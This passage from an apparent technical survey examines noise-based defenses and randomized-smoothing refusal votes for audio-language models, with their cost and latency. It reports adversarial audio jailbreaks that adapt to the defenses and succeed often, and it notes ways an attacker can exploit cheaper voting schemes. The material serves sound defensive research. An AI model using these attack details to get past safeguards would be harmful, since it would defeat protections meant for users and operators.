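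Djanibekov and colleagues measured how quickly understanding declines. They had Qwen2-Audio transcribe two standard collections of read speech, one clear and one more difficult. In a separate audio chat test, they had a language model rate Qwen2-Audio's answers from 1 to 10.

| Added noise | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, difficult speech | Answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 5.3% | 6.77 |
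| Low | 7.3% | 21.3% | 5.96 |
| Medium | 15.6% | 40.6% | 5.47 |
| High | 27.9% | 58.1% | 5.25 |

If word errors were independent, Qwen2-Audio would transcribe a clear ten-word request perfectly 77 percent of the time without noise, but 4 percent at the highest noise level. Djanibekov and colleagues judged the defenses by searching answers for telltale phrases, and acknowledge that this may count irrelevant or meaningless answers as safe.

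The same problem affects their finding that random noise alone never led to a harmful answer. That test also used the highest noise level, so the model may have given some of the harmless answers because it misunderstood the question. The finding is therefore weaker evidence that the model still refuses when noise is added than it first seems.

Jin and colleagues found that noise raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9 to 12.1 percent, so it did make speech harder to understand. Attacks based on wording still succeeded almost as often, at 31.3 percent on average without noise and 30.5 percent with it. The large drop in success for attacks based on optimized sound therefore probably came mainly from the noise disrupting the attacker's signal, rather than from the model misunderstanding the request. The comparison isn't perfect, since a long persuasive request may survive a few lost words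 better than a short question.

PALS training avoids part of this problem because nothing masks the request when the assistant is in use. To test a refusal vote, researchers would need to count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately, and include harmful requests that carry no attack. If the assistant refused those requests without noise but gave irrelevant answers with it, the noise would be too loud.

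### Attackers who know about the defense

Most of these results come from attacks prepared against an undefended model. Peri and colleagues also tested the pretrained FlanT5 model against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew about the noise. With noise at 24 decibels, the ordinary attack succeeded 2.5 percent of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded 68.2 percent of the time. The adaptive attack needed a much louder perturbation, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels instead of 60. This raised the perturbation's amplitude from a thousandth of the speech's amplitude to about a third.

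Needing a louder sound is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to hide it from the user, but it matters much less when the user is the attacker. Peri and colleagues also limited the attack's computation and warn that a more determined attacker could succeed more often.

Jin and colleagues found a similar gap on LLaMA-Omni. Gaussian noise let through 54.8 percent of ordinary AdvWave attacks and more than 70 percent of adaptive ones. The four other defenses they compared with ALMGuard also let through more than 70 percent of the adaptive attacks. ALMGuard did best, but it still let through about two thirds of them, up from 2.9 percent of the ordinary attacks.

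Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defense holds against a highly capable attacker because their attacks used complete access to the model. However, they made those attacks against the undefended model and added the defense afterwards, so the attacks did not take the defense into account. Liao and colleagues state that they did not cover attacks aimed at their defense, and Feng and colleagues call for adaptive tests in future work.

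Shamsaie and Modarressi gave their attackers full knowledge of every defense they compared. The 9.1 percent attack success rate with PALS training is therefore more informative than the single-digit rates from non-adaptive tests, though a better attack could still raise it.

In Olivier and Raj's speech-recognition experiments, adding a vote to the noise did not force adaptive attackers to make their attacks any louder. Whether a refusal vote would do better depends on how many noised copies of one attacked recording still draw a harmful answer. Peri and colleagues stopped each attack at the first harmful answer, so their 68.2 percent is the share of recordings on which the attack worked once. To defeat a vote, an attack would have to work on most copies of the same recording, which that figure does not measure.

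## What the extra sampling costs

A refusal vote among eleven noised copies requires running the audio-language model eleven times for every request, including the harmless ones. About ten copies are enough for a vote that can stop many attacks, but a certificate with a useful radius takes hundreds or thousands.

### Copies for a vote and copies for a certificate

Robey and colleagues typically use no more than 20 copies. They justify the extra queries by comparing them with the attacker's. GCG queries a model about 256,000 times to produce one adversarial suffix, which they describe as five to six orders of magnitude more than SmoothLLM needs. With 10 to 20 copies, the ratio is about 13,000 to 26,000, or four orders of magnitude. The comparison also understates the defense's computation, because an attacker can generate a suffix once and reuse it, while the operator must run the copies on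 every request, and most requests come from ordinary users.

Certifying a prediction takes much longer than making one. When Cohen and colleagues smoothed their ImageNet classifier, predicting a label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, and certifying a radius from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

The table shows the largest radius that a vote can certify at an error rate of α = 0.001, calculated with the formula for unanimous votes, R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). It also shows the radius that remains if a single copy disagrees.

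| Copies | Lower bound on the label's probability, all agree | Radius, all agree | Radius, one disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 46.4% | none | none |
| 10 | 50.1% | 0.003σ | none |
| 20 | 70.8% | 0.55σ | 0.31σ |
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 2.36σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 3.11σ |

Nine copies can't certify anything, even when they all agree, because nine fair coins all land heads about once in 512 tries, which is more often than the permitted error rate α. Ten fair coins all land heads about once in 1,024 tries, just under the limit. Going from 100 copies to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and extends the certificate only to perturbations 4.3 decibels louder.

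### How the radius grows with the number of copies

Seferis and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for choosing the number of copies. It compares the average radius from n copies with the radius that unlimited sampling would give:

R(n) / R(∞) ≈ 1 − 1.64 z/√n.

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, so z = 3.29 for α = 0.001. According to the formula, 100 copies give 46 percent of the full radius, 1,000 give 83 percent and 10,000 give 95 percent.

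The derivation replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal approximation and Φ⁻¹ with a simpler function. It also assumes that the winning label has a probability of at least 70 percent on nearly every input, and it treats one factor in the formula as almost constant above that level, though the factor varies a good deal. If that factor is calculated separately for each probability, the 1.64 becomes about 2.5 at 70 percent, 1.3 at 95 percent and 2.8 at 99.9 percent. The rule also gives a negative radius for fewer than 30 copies, so an operator can't use it to plan a small vote.

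In the experiment on harmful prompts with LLaVA 1.6, the average radius with 100 copies was about 60 percent of that with 1,000 copies and about half of that with 10,000. The formula predicts 56 and 49 percent, which is close. But this is only a weak test of the formula, because unanimous votes would give almost the same ratios (61 and 47 percent, from the table above), and most of the prompts did have a probability of "harmless" close to one.

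Seferis and colleagues also suggest using a handful of copies to spot requests that will never get a certificate, such as the prompt that LLaVA mostly answered harmfully. This avoids running thousands of copies of those requests.

### What batching hides

On a machine with four A100 GPUs, Seferis and colleagues measured a run time of about 1.6 seconds for any number of copies up to roughly 50, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. By these figures, a vote among eleven copies would take no longer than a single answer.

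A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. It can then apply those weights to many copies of the request in the same step. A single answer leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, so extra copies add little to the wait until that capacity is used up. Seferis and colleagues expect doubling the number of GPUs to halve the wait, but it does not reduce the amount of computation.

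They add in a footnote that the advantage may not hold in production, where a server groups requests from different users into the same batch. For example, a server that can process 50 answers at once can serve 50 users without smoothing, but only four with eleven copies per request. A busy operator has no idle capacity for the extra copies, so the vote requires about eleven times as much hardware even if no individual user waits longer.

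### A budget for one spoken request

Feng and colleagues published timings that allow a rough budget. On requests that all ten of their audio-language models answered, the average answer had 276 tokens and took 5.35 seconds, and a judge took another 0.99 seconds to label it. On requests that all ten refused, the averages were 78 tokens, 2.15 seconds and 0.64 seconds. The budget below rests on four assumptions:

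- The request lasts five seconds and becomes 31 vectors, as in Qwen3.5-Omni.
- The encoder processes every noised copy from scratch, because the noise changes the whole recording.
- All eleven answers have the average length, and the judge reads each of them in full.
- Running copies side by side does not slow any of them down.

| | Answered, one copy | Answered, eleven copies | Refused, one copy | Refused, eleven copies |
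|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio to encode | 5 s | 55 s | 5 s | 55 s |
| Vectors for the language model | 31 | 341 | 31 | 341 |
| Answer tokens | 276 | 3,036 | 78 | 858 |
| Judge calls | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Total running time | 5.4 s | 69.8 s | 2.1 s | 30.7 s |
| Delay with all copies at once | 5.4 s | 6.3 s | 2.1 s | 2.8 s |

The vote takes 13 times as long to run as an undefended answer, and the judge accounts for about a sixth of the total. These times include encoding the audio, which Feng and colleagues did not measure separately. Answers differ in length, so a system that waits for all eleven has to wait for the longest.

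Answering 1,000 noised copies of a request to obtain a certificate would take 276,000 tokens and an hour and 46 minutes of running time. Certifying a classifier that only screens the recording would take a little over two minutes for the same number of copies, since the one Feng and colleagues tested needs 0.136 seconds per copy.

### Writing fewer tokens and running fewer copies

Most of the 3,036 tokens are in answers the user never hears. The operator can avoid generating most of them by judging only the opening of each answer. Hase and colleagues smooth only the first 20 tokens for the same reason. If eleven copies write 20 tokens each and one continues to 276, the total is 476 tokens, or 1.7 times a single answer. This works better with a refusal judge, because 20 tokens are usually enough to detect a refusal but seldom enough to detect harm. The remaining 256 tokens go out unchecked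 unless a judge reads them too.

The assistant can also save computation by cancelling whatever is still running once the result is settled. With eleven votes, that happens at the sixth matching vote. Five are never enough, because the other six could all disagree. *EMS* (2026) uses this reasoning to set the smallest number of votes worth collecting when several models vote. *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) calls this early stopping exact curtailment, because it always gives the same verdict as the full vote.

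Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, had language models answer questions up to 16 times, stopping once the winning answer was certain. This saved 28 to 30 percent of the calls and changed none of the results. They also proved that when the list of possible answers is known, no rule based only on the votes so far can stop sooner and still guarantee the same result.

If the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of the copies of a harmless request, running the copies one after another settles the vote after an average of 6.2 copies. The average rises to 7.5 copies at a refusal rate of 20 percent and 9.3 at 50 percent. But six answers in a row, each with its judge call, take 38 seconds. Running six copies at once is much faster, and the other five are needed only if the first six disagree. At a refusal rate of 3 percent, this method uses an average of 6.8 copies, and the first six agree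 83 percent of the time. The other 17 percent of requests need a second round, which doubles the delay.

The operator can save more by accepting a small change in the vote. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that ten samples are enough when a model settles on one answer immediately, but even a thousand may be too few when it is truly divided. So it makes sense to start with three copies and run eight more only if they disagree. The harmless request above would then need 3.7 copies on average. But for an attack that succeeds on 20 percent of copies, the chance of a harmful verdict rises from 1.2 to 1.7 percent, so an attacker who keeps resubmitting the recording needs 57 attempts on average instead of 86.

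The next table compares these methods for a harmless request with a 3 percent refusal rate and a 276-token answer.

| Method | Average copies | Average answer tokens | Same verdict as the full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven complete answers | 11 | 3,036 | – |
| Eleven openings, then one complete answer | 11 | 476 | Usually |
| Six complete answers, five more if they disagree | 6.8 | 1,890 | Always |
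| Three complete answers, eight more if they disagree | 3.7 | 1,020 | Usually |
| Six openings, five more if they disagree, then one complete answer | 6.8 | 390 | Usually |

The last method writes only 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant. Encoding the audio then makes up a larger part of the computation, since every copy still has to go through the encoder. An attacker can also deliberately submit recordings that split the vote, which forces the system to run all eleven copies for each one.

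### Which savings keep a certificate valid

The usual certificate requires the operator to fix the number of copies before looking at any votes. As Voráček (2024) explains in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, an operator who finds that 100,000 copies are too few can't draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the permitted error rate α. Each additional test would increase the chance of getting a misleading run of votes.

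If the system runs more copies because the early votes split, a fixed-sample certificate is no longer valid. Judging only the opening of each answer keeps the certificate valid as long as the judge always reads the same number of tokens, but the certificate then covers only the label of the opening.

If the operator stops at six matching votes, the certificate stays valid as long as the five missing copies are counted as disagreeing, but six votes out of eleven are too few to certify any radius. Stopping early loses little, because even eleven unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.08σ.

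Curtailment is more useful when the operator chooses a radius in advance. Certifying a radius of 2σ with 1,000 copies requires at least 991 of them to agree. Once ten have disagreed, certification at that radius is impossible, and the operator can stop sampling without affecting the validity of the procedure.

The simplest valid way to add copies as needed is to plan several stages and divide α among them. Voráček describes an earlier method with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, each allowed a quarter of α. With only a quarter of α, 100 unanimous votes certify a slightly smaller radius, 1.41σ instead of 1.50σ.

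Voráček's own method uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so the operator can stop at any point. One version tests whether the label's probability could be, say, 0.9 by simulating a gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if 0.9 were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If that happens, the procedure rules out 0.9 at α = 0.001. It tests every other probability the same way, and those it has not ruled out form the current interval.

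On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image could be certified at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the staged method. At a radius of 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623. Both are far below the 100,000 copies researchers normally use per image, but still far above what an assistant could run during a conversation.

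*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models without a preset list of possible answers. Its procedure certifies that an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one, and it controls the error rate no matter how the operator decides when to stop sampling. For a refusal vote, this could confirm that refusal is the most common label, but computing a certified radius also requires a lower bound on how common refusal is.

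*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a substitute for the standard certificate that needs less computation. It calibrates the substitute against the standard certificate, but guarantees the error rate only on average across inputs, not for each input. This is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the input, since the attacker can look for cases where the substitute is wrong.

### Waiting for the vote before speaking

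A voice assistant that stays silent for six seconds may seem to have stopped working, while the same added delay in a text assistant is just annoying. An undefended voice assistant can start speaking after writing the first few words and write the rest while it speaks, because a 276-token answer is roughly 200 words and takes well over a minute to say. The user notices only the delay before the first word.

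A vote on complete answers removes this advantage, because the assistant can't speak until it has written and judged enough of them to settle the result. A straight line through the two average timings from Feng and colleagues suggests that a model needs about 0.9 seconds before its first token and 16 milliseconds for each one after that. The judge needs about half a second plus a little for each token.

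| What the assistant does before speaking | Silence |
|---|---|
| Writes its first words, with no defense | about 0.9 s |
| Writes and judges eleven 20-token openings at once | about 1.7 s |
| Writes and judges eleven complete answers at once | about 6.3 s |

These times are averages for open models on one research setup, and a commercial service could be much faster, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds. Even voting on just the openings of the answers nearly doubles the wait before the assistant speaks, and the judge takes up most of the added time. For a system meant to reply within a second, a small classifier trained to recognize refusals would be a better judge than a general language model. Token voting, as in RESTA, needs no judge.

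The assistant can also judge the rest of its answer while it speaks the opening. It writes faster than it talks, so it could catch a harmful passage and stop before speaking it. The answer would break off in the middle, which is awkward but safer than letting the user hear the rest.

Voting is harder to add to assistants that listen while they speak, like the one Shamsaie and Modarressi defended. Requests to such a system have no clear end at which to start the copies. It would have to run eleven copies of the model for the whole conversation, including the pauses, so a ten-minute call would take 110 minutes of processing. The copies would also start speaking at different moments. The user would hear only one, and the other ten would have to continue from its words instead of their own output. If the user interrupted, all eleven would need to respond before the next vote could begin.

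*RRISE* (2026) notes that adaptive sampling methods such as early stopping reduce the average computation needed for a certificate, but still have to run the model on noised inputs while the user waits.

### Paying during training instead

The operator can avoid the delay by training the model to handle noise and then answering a single copy. PALS training takes about 1.4 times as long as ordinary training and adds no computation to each request. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj trained a recognizer on clean speech, then needed only one pass through the training data with added noise to adapt it. That pass reduced word errors far more than voting did.

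The extra training is done once for each version of the model, whereas a vote among eleven copies adds ten answers to every request. If the training took as much compute as answering ten million requests, the vote would use more compute after one million requests, which an assistant with many users would reach quickly. When the model is updated, the operator has to repeat the training, while the vote needs only a new check of its noise level and judge.

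Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that training on noise can also lower accuracy on clean inputs, and that smoothing is much less appealing as an addition to a finished model if the model needs retraining first. Their method needs no training on noise. It replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the classifier's output probabilities, and it cut the computation needed to certify an image nearly tenfold. They tested it on image classifiers with fixed lists of labels. To use it, an assistant would first need a judge that gives a probability for each label.

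Training alone also provides no certificate, because a single answer doesn't show how the model would respond to other noised copies. The two approaches can work together, because a model that handles noise well gives more consistent votes, so early stopping avoids more of the sampling. An operator who can reach the model only through a paid interface cannot retrain it and has to pay for the copies.
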